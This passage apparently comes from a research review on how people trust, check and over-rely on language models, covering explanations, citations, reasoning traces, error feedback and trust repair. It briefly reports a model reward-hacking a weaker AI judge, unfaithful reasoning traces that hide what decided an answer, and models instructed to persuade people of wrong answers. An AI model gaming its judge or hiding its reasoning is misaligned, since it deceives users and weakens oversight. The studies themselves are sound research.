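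These flaws make Wen and colleagues' figures a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people, but evaluators with the passage in front of them did accept more wrong answers from the trained model. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. Their model still got 28% of the questions wrong after training, and people may have found those wrong answers more convincing than the ones it gave before training.

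A test on a newer model suggests that the problem does not depend on missing information. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged each solution without knowing the correct answer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then declined, while the judge's approval kept rising. The judge also got worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

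Having a second copy of the model criticize each solution largely prevented the decline. But the researchers had to limit the length of the criticisms, because in early trials the critic won nearly every time by writing long ones. The judge in this experiment was another AI, so its rising approval doesn't show how many people the wrong solutions would have convinced.

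## Do explanations and citations help people tell right from wrong?

Language models usually give reasons with their answers, and many products add links to sources. Users who read the reasons and open the sources may notice when an answer is wrong. But reasons and links could also make every answer look well founded, so that people more readily believe wrong answers as well as right ones.

An experiment can test whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones by measuring how often people accept each kind. If explanations help, people who see them will accept more right answers, and either fewer wrong ones or the same number. If explanations only make people more trusting, people who see them will accept more of both.

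### Explanations and sources compared

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) first describes a study in which 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. People ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

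People then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8. Over both rounds, they reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked a source. Some said they trusted ChatGPT less when it contradicted itself.

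In a preregistered follow-up experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which got half of them wrong. Theta's answers came with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without three links. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
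|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. As feared, explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by about 5 percentage points, as well as raising agreement with right answers by 11. Sources, as hoped, raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

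The best combination for users depends on how often the model is wrong. In the experiment, people got slightly more questions right with sources alone (52.6%) than with sources and an explanation (51.5%). If Theta had been wrong only 10% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have got about 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both. Making people more willing to agree with the model raises their accuracy when most of its answers are right, even though they also accept more of its errors.

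Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. Because the contradictions arose by chance, and in only three questions, part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

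### Fact-checking with a wrong explanation

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a dataset whose contributors wrote them to fool other people. The researchers divided participants into five groups of 16 and gave each group different help. The table shows how many judgments were correct when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation reached the right verdict and when it did not.

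| What people saw with the claim | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments from ChatGPT for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people judged 74% of claims correctly with the explanation and 73% with the passages. They were faster with the explanation, taking about 1 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help.

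ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims, so people who read its explanations would have done slightly better by accepting every verdict. When they rejected a correct explanation, they were usually relying on their own knowledge or guessing. The most common reason they caught a wrong one was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected a claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then listed facts that supported the claim. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will have fewer such clues.

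Giving people the passages as well as the explanation did not make them better at judging the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong. They spent 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than with the passages alone.

Showing people arguments for both sides made them much less likely to follow ChatGPT's errors, but also less likely to benefit when it was right. They probably benefited less partly because they did not see ChatGPT's own verdict. By the figures in the table, showing both sides would lead to higher overall accuracy than ordinary explanations only if the model were wrong on more than 40% of claims.

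*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested two-sided explanations with a model that was wrong half the time. High-school graduates judged whether the model had correctly solved problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, most of whom could not solve the problems themselves. They accepted 58% of wrong answers with a one-sided explanation and 47% with a two-sided one. For right answers, the figures were 74% and 68%. By the same calculation, two-sided explanations would help overall only if the model were wrong on more than about 36% of problems. Both thresholds are rough because the studies were small, but leading models are wrong less often than that on most questions.

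### Trust ratings can hide the effect

The headline experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows that the result can depend heavily on how researchers ask about trust. Participants trusted responses with an explanation more when they ranked several responses side by side. When they rated each response separately, explanations made no significant difference, and average ratings were close to 4 out of 5 whatever the response contained.

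The ranking result may also overstate how much people like explanations. The response without an explanation opened by saying that the assistant had thought carefully, and some participants said this kind of phrase made them distrustful. The separate ratings are closer to ordinary use, because chatbot users normally see one response at a time. But neither measure shows whether explanations help people spot errors, because a headline is not right or wrong in the way a factual answer is.

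### What a citation does before anyone opens it

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers added zero, one or five links to the answers. Some participants got links that a search engine had found for the answer, and others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

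In one study, people trusted answers more when they came with links, even random ones, and relevant links raised trust further. Five links had no more effect than one. The researchers treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so the results are less certain than the reported statistics suggest. They also did not check whether the answers were right, so the extra trust may often have been deserved.

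Participants checked the links on only 193 of the 1,976 answers with links (9.8%), even though the researchers counted hovering over a link to see its web address as a check. After checking random links, people gave the answers an average rating of 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without links. Seeing the address may have removed the benefit of a random link, but people may also have looked because they already doubted the answer.

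Kim and colleagues recorded whether participants clicked on sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, while 45 opened at least one on all four questions that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but left them closed. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful in other ways. Even when people opened a source, they answered wrongly in nearly two-thirds of these cases, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

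Explanations and sources also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no sources or explanation, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask. With sources, 47% did, and with both sources and an explanation, 26% did. People who don't want to ask anything further may also not bother to open the sources.

### When the source does not support the claim

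In a pilot study for a 2025 workshop, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park tested whether a hedge prompts people to open a mismatched source. Six people answered quiz questions with a chatbot. Half the answers began with "I'm not sure", and half cited a working page that had nothing to do with the answer. Participants opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of the others. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of answers with a mismatched one.

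These results suggest that a hedge can prompt people to open the source, and that people who open it notice an obvious mismatch with the answer. But six participants are too few to establish either effect, and the published averages are hard to reconcile. They imply that when people did not check the source, they accepted nearly all the mismatched answers but only about 62% of the matching ones, even though they had no way to tell the two apart.

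Ding and colleagues' experiment was much larger and measured trust, but it didn't record whether people used the answers. Neither study shows how people react to a less obvious mismatch, where the cited page is on the right topic but doesn't contain the claim.

In the pilot, half the answers were correct, but the researchers did not report separately how often participants accepted right and wrong answers. An answer with a mismatched citation can still be right, so some of the rejections may have been underreliance.

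### Whether visible reasoning helps people catch errors

Some users read a reasoning model's working, called its reasoning trace, when a product shows it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users, and eight said they read traces sometimes or often. However, most users have no established way of inspecting them.

The entrance-exam study compared people who saw only the model's answer with people who also saw its full trace. People accepted 75% of right answers with the trace and 60% without it, but they accepted 54% of wrong answers either way, so there is no sign that the traces helped them catch errors. The researchers call traces persuasive but uninformative. Their results can also be read more favourably, since people with the trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% without it, and two-sided explanations did no better than the trace. Each acceptance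 rate comes from only about 100 judgments, so even the 15-point difference is uncertain.

People can find errors in a trace when they are looking for them and the trace is easy to follow. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions in six formats, with one error planted in some of the solutions. In plain step-by-step solutions, participants found the step with the error 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of correct solutions. When solutions stated a plan before carrying it out, participants found the step with the error 57.1% of the time and reported an error in 19.2% of correct solutions, but more of them chose this format as their favourite than any other.

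Each of these rates is based on fewer than 50 judgments, so a few people could account for the differences in false alarms. The errors were also easy to identify, such as a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem. The 95.5% therefore shows how well people can find a faulty step in a readable solution when asked to look for one.

Missing steps in a model's reasoning are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture, a short scenario and a model's moral judgment of it, along with the model's reasoning. They left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69% of participants said yes if it contained a contradiction, 66% if it contained an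 invented detail, 39% if it was missing a step and 16% if it was intact.

Some readers may have thought the missing steps were too obvious to state. But missing steps were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in unaltered reasoning from six models. People who missed an error agreed with the judgment about as much (4.08 out of 7) as people who read intact reasoning (4.21), while people who reported the error averaged 3.30. Noticing a flaw may have lowered their agreement, or disagreeing with the judgment may have led them to look for flaws.

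Confident wording made people less likely to report an error (40.5%, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording). These averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was intact, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. However, the effect was largest when the reasoning had missing steps.

### What an unfaithful trace does

An unfaithful trace can leave out whatever changed the model's answer, as in the temple-mound example, and people are poor at noticing what is missing. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to check. If a trace contains a mathematical proof, a reader can check each step, and a valid proof establishes the result even if the model found the answer another way. But when a trace lists reasons for preferring one job applicant, checking that each one is true would not reveal whether something unmentioned, such as the applicant's name, decided the outcome.

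None of these experiments used a faithfulness test to select traces and then compared how people judged the faithful and unfaithful ones. In the entrance-exam study, which comes closest, a second model wrote the one-sided explanations after the first model had answered, so they could not have produced the answer. Participants still found them helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the first model's actual working. When people found the actual working helpful, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgments were right. People's sense that they understand a model's reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the explanation is faithful or the answer is correct.

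### When a reason or source helps

To help people judge an answer, a reason or source has to be easier to check than the answer itself. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people verify only when the effort is low enough. A link to the table that contains a vacancy rate can save an analyst a search. If the link leads to a 200-page report instead, checking it may take longer than looking up the rate in official statistics. An explanation based on physics is little help to someone who can't follow the equations.

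The user also has to make the check, and the check has to expose the error. The share of errors that users catch this way is

share caught = share of wrong answers checked × share of checks that expose the error × share of exposed errors the user notices

Suppose a user opens the sources for 10% of wrong answers, the sources expose the error in 80% of those cases, and the user notices 80% of the exposed errors. The user would then catch 6.4% of all the errors by checking sources. Better sources and more careful reading could raise this to 10% at most. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened a source for about a quarter of the wrong answers that came with sources, so even perfect sources could have exposed only about a quarter of those errors.

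Opening a source can also strengthen a false belief. If the housing report misprints the figure as 3.1%, an analyst who checks the report will become more confident in the wrong figure.

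## How do trust and reliance change as people meet more errors?

Users' trust in a model would become better calibrated if it fell a little each time they checked a source and found an answer wrong, and rose a little each time they confirmed one. In experiments with older systems, people reacted more strongly than this to visible errors, but in experiments with language models they often did not react at all unless someone told them that an answer was wrong.

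### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

The expectation that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes comes in large part from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well past applicants had gone on to do. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first practiced on 15 applicants and saw how far the model's forecasts, their own, or both had missed the true results. Others skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more applicants.

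People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had skipped the practice and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Yet choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on themselves. The same happened in three more studies, and in two of them the model's errors were about half the size of the participants'. In three of the four studies, this was true even of people who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster. Confidence in the human forecaster fell significantly in only one study, although the human made larger errors than the model.

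People may have been right to lose some confidence in the model. In the first study, it missed an applicant's true rank by about 23 percentile points on average, so anyone who had expected better had good reason to think less of it. But after seeing the model perform, most people made the costly choice to bet on their own forecasts, even though they were about equally confident in the model's.

People were more confident in the model than in themselves before they saw any results. This fits with the finding in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. People may therefore prefer an algorithm at first and turn against it once they see its errors.

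Users of language models may not do the same, because these experiments differed from ordinary chatbot use in two ways. Participants saw the true result after every practice forecast, while chatbot users are rarely shown the correct answer. Participants also had to decide in advance whether to use the statistical model for all ten forecasts, while a chatbot user can accept one answer, edit the next and discard a third. This freedom may reduce the aversion, since Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

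### A run of confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment that tracked people's reactions to errors over a 60-round betting game with a simulated question-answering system. In each round, players saw a question, the system's answer and its stated confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and immediately learned whether they had won. The questions had fictional premises, so players couldn't know or look up the answers and had only the stated confidence to go by.

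In normal rounds, the system was right 70% of the time and tended to state higher confidence when it was right (45% to 85%) than when it was wrong (20% to 55%). One group had only normal rounds. A second group had ten normal rounds, then five in which the system was wrong but stated a confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 more normal rounds.

Bets averaged 7 cents in the first group and 5 cents in the group that saw the five confident errors. Comparing each player's bets before and after the errors gives a smaller drop of about 1.4 cents. Players in the second group also became worse at judging when the system was right, with 78% of their judgments correct compared with 89%.

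Players bet on their own judgment and could win by betting that an answer was wrong. A lower bet therefore means that a player trusted the system's stated confidence less as a guide to whether an answer was right, which is not quite the same as trusting its answers less.

A third group saw five correct answers with a stated confidence of only 10% to 40%. These underconfident answers lowered bets less than confident errors did, but they reduced later earnings nearly as much. Players gained about 4.2 cents per round after the five underconfident answers, compared with 4.0 cents after confident errors and 5.2 cents when they had seen neither.

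The researchers then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to round 40 | Average bet, after round 40 | Correct judgments, up to round 40 | Correct judgments, after round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
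| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

A single error had no significant effect on players' bets. Bets were lowest after five errors, and more errors did not reduce them further. With five or more errors, players' judgments improved later in the game, but their bets hardly rose. After five errors, for example, players judged 90% of the later answers correctly but bet only 5.3 cents.

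Such caution costs players money when they are more likely to be right than wrong, because wins and losses were equal in size and betting the full 10 cents would earn the most on average. Even players who met no confident errors bet too little by this standard, and confident errors lowered bets further.

The slow recovery may have been reasonable, depending on what players thought had gone wrong. The stated confidence was misleading in 5 of the first 15 rounds (a third), but in only 5 of all 60 (about 8%). Players who gave every round equal weight would have regained most of their lost confidence, while those who thought the system had malfunctioned once and might do so again would have had some reason to stay careful. The average session lasted under seven minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the caution would have lasted until the next day. It also didn't test whether an apology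 or correction from the system would have sped up the recovery.

### Spillover from one kind of question to another

Language models are better at some tasks than others, so users would ideally lower their trust only on the kinds of task where a model has failed. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether users do this by mixing labelled trivia and mathematics questions and making the system confidently wrong on only one kind.

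Players lowered their bets on both kinds of question, by 0.94 cents on the kind the system had failed on and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the drop carried over. In Lee and See's terms, the players' trust had some functional specificity, but not enough to limit their distrust to the kind of question on which the system had failed.

Some spillover makes sense when a single system produces all the answers, because errors on one kind of question may be a sign of errors on others. But it can also lead to underreliance. An analyst who catches a model inventing a vacancy rate might stop using it to correct grammar, even though it does that well. Spillover may be greater in ordinary use, where questions aren't labeled by type, or smaller if the tasks differ more than trivia and mathematics do.

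### When nobody tells people the answer was wrong

Both research groups told participants the correct answer after every practice forecast or bet. Jones and colleagues tested what happens without this feedback. In each of their first two experiments, about 125 students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

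Students saw the correct answer after each conversation in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2. The table shows how often they ended up agreeing with the model on the final question.

| The model's record in the first four conversations | With feedback (Experiment 1) | Without feedback (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

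The model's record affected whether students followed it only when they received feedback. Without feedback, they followed a model that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right four times.

Even with feedback, 61% is a high rate of agreement with a model that has just failed four times. The rate is high partly because the final question was one of those the student had been least sure about. The researchers estimated the probability of switching answers by chance as (1 − confidence)/2, so a person with no confidence would switch half the time. With an average confidence of 21%, about 40% of students would have switched by chance. The model was also right on the final question for half of the students, so many of those who agreed with it were not over-relying.

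Experiment 3 removed these complications. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. For the final question, they chose one that the student had answered correctly. Students' confidence in those answers averaged 95%. The model always supported the wrong answer, so every student who agreed with it was over-relying. Half of the students had conversations with the model, and the others saw only a one-line hint that gave its answer without reasons.

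| The model's record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

The model's record again made a difference only with feedback. In the conversations without feedback, the difference between 48% and 38% was not significant. Because the researchers assigned feedback at random, differences between the students in the first two experiments cannot explain the result.

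Feedback sometimes made people more likely to follow a mistake. When it confirmed that the model had been right four times, 67% of students gave up a correct answer to follow the model's first mistake, compared with 38% of those who had the same conversations without feedback. These students had learned from the feedback that the model was reliable, which had been true up to that point, but they could not tell from its usual performance that this particular answer was wrong.

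Conversation was much more persuasive than a hint, with 42% agreement overall compared with 17%. A good record did not clearly help more in conversation than with a hint. People apparently learned that the model's answers were worth following in much the same way whether or not it explained them, and conversation separately made the answers more persuasive.

### Doubting an answer without doubting the model

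Students without feedback still noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, students who disagreed with the model adopted its view 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. They also rated the always-right model as making fewer errors, at 3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for each of the other two models. But on the final question, they followed all three models about equally often.

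Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer but may have needed someone else to confirm the error before concluding that the model was unreliable. Students who received feedback also seem to have acted more trustingly than they felt. In a survey after the last conversation, they rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong model's advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, although 61% of them had just agreed with it on the final question.

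Earlier research on human advisers found that people can sometimes judge an adviser's quality without feedback, and Jones and colleagues discuss why their students could not. In a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger, people estimated the dates of historical events. Anyone with a rough idea of the period can tell that an adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 doesn't know the subject. People get no such clue from a two-option question, because a wrong answer looks no more absurd than a right one. In a study by Pescetelli and Yeung, people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works if their own answers are usually right. It could not work for the students, because Jones and colleagues chose questions so that half of the students' answers were wrong. People who ask a model about a familiar subject may therefore be better able to judge it without feedback than these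 students were.

People also could not tell from feedback why the model had been wrong. Students with the always-wrong model in Experiment 1 gave similar ratings to the explanations that it had made errors (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). Only the second explanation was true. A user who mistakes deliberate deception for an honest error might ask the model to explain itself again, which would give it another chance to persuade them.

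### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. They had expected people to start out wary and trust a model more as it proved itself. In Experiment 4, where everyone got feedback, people who disagreed with the model in the first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time. The figure was 90% after the model had given four confirmed right answers, which was not a significant increase, and 55% after it had been right half the time.

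The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence against any gain. The model argued for the right answer more often in the first conversations than in the final ones, which makes the two hard to compare, and there is little room for an increase when people start at 83%. When the researchers used only first conversations in which the model was equally likely to argue for either answer, agreement rose significantly, from 74% to 90%, though another version of the analysis fell just short of significance. The 67% and 38% in Experiment 3 also suggest that confirmed successes can increase reliance.

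Some people in Experiment 4 had a human adviser instead, and the adviser's record made little difference to them. They agreed with human advisers on the final question 51% of the time after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one. One possible reason is that human advisers often argued badly, so hearing that they had been right may not have made their next argument more convincing. The researchers had told them which answer to defend, and when that answer was right, they still made at least one false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. For example, one claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

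Prejudice about people and machines is a less likely reason, because the researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI. About half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI.

These results partly agree with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. In both, an imperfect record counted against the machine more than the human. But in the earlier studies it made people prefer the human forecaster, whereas here people still agreed with a language model that had been wrong half the time at least as often as with a human adviser who had a perfect record.

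### Whether true answers persuade better

People would have some protection even without feedback if true answers were much more persuasive than false ones, but the evidence from the four experiments is mixed. On the final question of Experiment 1, the model was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. In the first conversations of Experiments 1 and 2, it persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the final question of Experiment 4, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. The model succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a difference that was not quite significant.

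Much of the inconsistency comes from how confident people initially were. Across 677 pooled disagreements with a model, the model was more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong, by an estimated 1 percentage point or so among people who were 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. This gap arose mainly because people who were confident and correct were hard to persuade. It appeared when people conversed with the model but not when they saw one-line hints.

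Truth therefore helps most when people already know the answer, but they tend to ask models about things they don't know. Participants' confidence is also an unreliable guide, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

The advantage may be smaller still for ordinary errors. In these experiments, the true answer was usually the one the model would have given without instructions, so the model may have argued better for it because of its training rather than because it was true. When a model hallucinates, the false answer is the one it gives without instructions. The model also stopped defending a false answer in only 12 of the 677 conversations, but excluding them made the overall advantage of truth fall just short of statistical significance.

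### How much of a model's record a user sees

The betting game and the conversations both indicate that errors reduce reliance when people learn of them. Players lost money on each confident error and became cautious for the rest of the game. Students who never saw the correct answers carried on as before. Shaw and Nave's third study fits this pattern, since people who received payment and feedback rejected about twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers, though payment may account for some of the difference.

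In ordinary use, people learn of some errors and miss others. The error rate they experience is

apparent error rate = real error rate × share of errors the user learns of

If a model gives 10 wrong answers in 100 and the user notices only two of them, the model appears to be wrong 2% of the time. That user could match their trust exactly to the errors they noticed and still trust the model too much. Errors that are easy to see, such as dead links, will also make up a larger share of the errors users notice than of the errors the model makes, so a developer who fixed only those could gain trust without making the model's figures any more accurate.

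Of the 187 language model users in Ryser and colleagues' survey, 68% reported noticing a hallucination, 18% reported that they had not, and 14% were unsure. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. At least two people seem to have lost trust when they saw the survey's example of a hallucination. One of them had often used the model to summarize texts and now doubted whether to keep using it. The survey recorded what people remembered at a single point in time, so it cannot show how their trust had developed.

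Familiarity with a language model may not be enough to teach people about its errors. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, found that familiarity alone did not predict trust, while students who knew less about how such models work reported more trust. These are correlations, and students who were already sceptical may have taken more interest in how the models work.

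Jones and colleagues' experiments leave out much of ordinary use. Each participant had five short conversations in one session, with a model that the researchers had instructed to persuade. Participants earned nothing extra for being right and were told not to look anything up. Feedback was either complete and immediate or absent, whereas a real user may discover weeks later that a figure was wrong, or hear it from a colleague who may be mistaken. The experiments give strong evidence that feedback matters, but much weaker evidence about how often people would follow a model that makes occasional, unintended errors.

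For a master's thesis, *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, Rejc (2026) had 18 people carry out more practical tasks with faulty guidance from a language model, shown through an augmented-reality display. Trust again fell after the early errors, and then it levelled off. Eye tracking suggested that people with higher trust checked less. With so few participants, these findings are only suggestive.

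### Changes over months of use

Some of the best evidence on longer use comes from Claude Code, an Anthropic product in which a model writes and runs code. In early 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve its actions, but they could let it proceed without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had several hundred sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the model more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

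Experienced users therefore seem to supervise differently, not just less. They let the model work and step in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step in advance. This can use their attention better if they notice problems in time, but it protects them less against actions that cannot be undone.

The rise in automatic approval is an uncertain measure of trust. Manual approval was the default at the time, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's report, so part of the rise may come from users discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start. People who lost trust may also have stopped using the product, which would make the remaining experienced users a more trusting group. Approving a model's commands also differs from believing its factual claims, and a programmer who lets the model edit files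 freely might still look up every statistic it provides.

Users may also have been right to supervise less, because the tool improved. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Success rates rose, and the share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. A check should be less of a burden than the errors it prevents, so people should check less as errors become rarer. These figures are indirect evidence of improvement, however, because a model rated success from the transcripts, and the share spent fixing code may have fallen partly because people began using the tool for other work, such as data analysis.

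Coding also gives users more feedback than most uses of a chatbot, because a program that fails its tests reveals an error without anyone having to look it up. In sessions that ran into such trouble, users who appeared to be novices abandoned the task with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The novices may have lost trust in the tool, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict, or they may not have known how to correct it.

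### Habit or justified trust

People can also check less out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which promotes an automated replacement for manual approval, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the model proposes. It also reports that paid testers caught about 17% of clearly dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

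A 97% approval rate alone could be appropriate, since most commands are safe. The decline among the testers is better evidence that people approve commands out of habit. After fifty safe prompts, testers had reason to expect the next one to be safe, but those still reading should have noticed an obviously dangerous command. Some of the decline may have another cause, because testers who clicked through prompts without reading would have reached the fiftieth one sooner. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people still pay some attention. They may think more about a decision that comes up rarely and shapes the rest of the work than about one they make dozens of times a day.

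Habit can also lead people to check a model they trust. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that checking a chatbot can be a routine part of using it rather than a sign of distrust. An analyst who compares every figure with its source because office procedure requires it may still trust the model a great deal. How often people check, like continued use, is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust the model.

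To distinguish habit from justified trust, researchers would need to follow the same users over time and know how often the model was wrong and how many of its errors those users discovered. They could then see how users' checking changes when the error rate changes, for example after an update makes the model worse at a particular task. Users whose checking reflected the model's record would check its work on that task more once they discovered the new errors. Users acting out of habit would check as much as before, but so would users who never discovered the errors.

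## Can trust be restored after an error?

Someone who has given bad advice can apologize, explain what happened, correct the mistake or deny being at fault. Researchers call these responses trust repair. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) defines trust repair as actions that a trusted party takes to restore trust after a real or perceived violation. By this definition, a repair can succeed without the trusted party becoming more reliable.

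Suppose a model answers 80% of an analyst's questions correctly, but the analyst expects 90%. After catching a false vacancy rate, the analyst lowers the estimate to 80%. If an apology then raises the estimate back to 90%, the apology has restored trust but made it less well calibrated, and the analyst will probably check too little. People can also lose too much trust, as players in the betting game may have done when they stayed cautious long after the confident errors. If the analyst's estimate had fallen to 50%, a repair that raised it to 80% would reduce underreliance. Because reliability varies by task, a good repair might restore trust in a model's grammar but not in its statistics.

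### Apology and denial

Apologies work better after some failures than others. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), 200 students played a manager hiring a tax accountant. In a filmed interview, the recruiter told the candidate that her references said she had filed a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. Others heard that she had done it deliberately, a failure of integrity. The candidate either apologized and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

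Apology generally worked better than denial when the accusation against a job candidate concerned her competence, and the reverse was true when it concerned her integrity. This pattern appeared in ratings of her integrity and in students' willingness to hire her and give her responsibilities, but it was not significant for ratings of her competence.

The researchers' explanation is that an apology both confirms guilt and signals an effort to do better. People tend to excuse a single poor performance because even competent people have bad days, so the signal of improvement outweighs the admission of guilt. They treat a single dishonest act as much stronger evidence of character because they think an honest person would never commit it, so admitting to one does more damage than the signal of improvement can undo. Fuoli and colleagues cite later experiments that found the same pattern.

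In a second study, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether the candidate was guilty. Trust was lower when the ruling contradicted her response than when it matched. But if she had misfiled the return deliberately, she scored almost as well on most measures after a false denial as after an honest apology. People's trust may therefore be a poor guide to which response was honest.

Neither an apology nor a denial seems to have restored trust completely. Trust ratings after either were generally lower than those a separate group of students gave before hearing the accusation.

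### What a made-up source looks like

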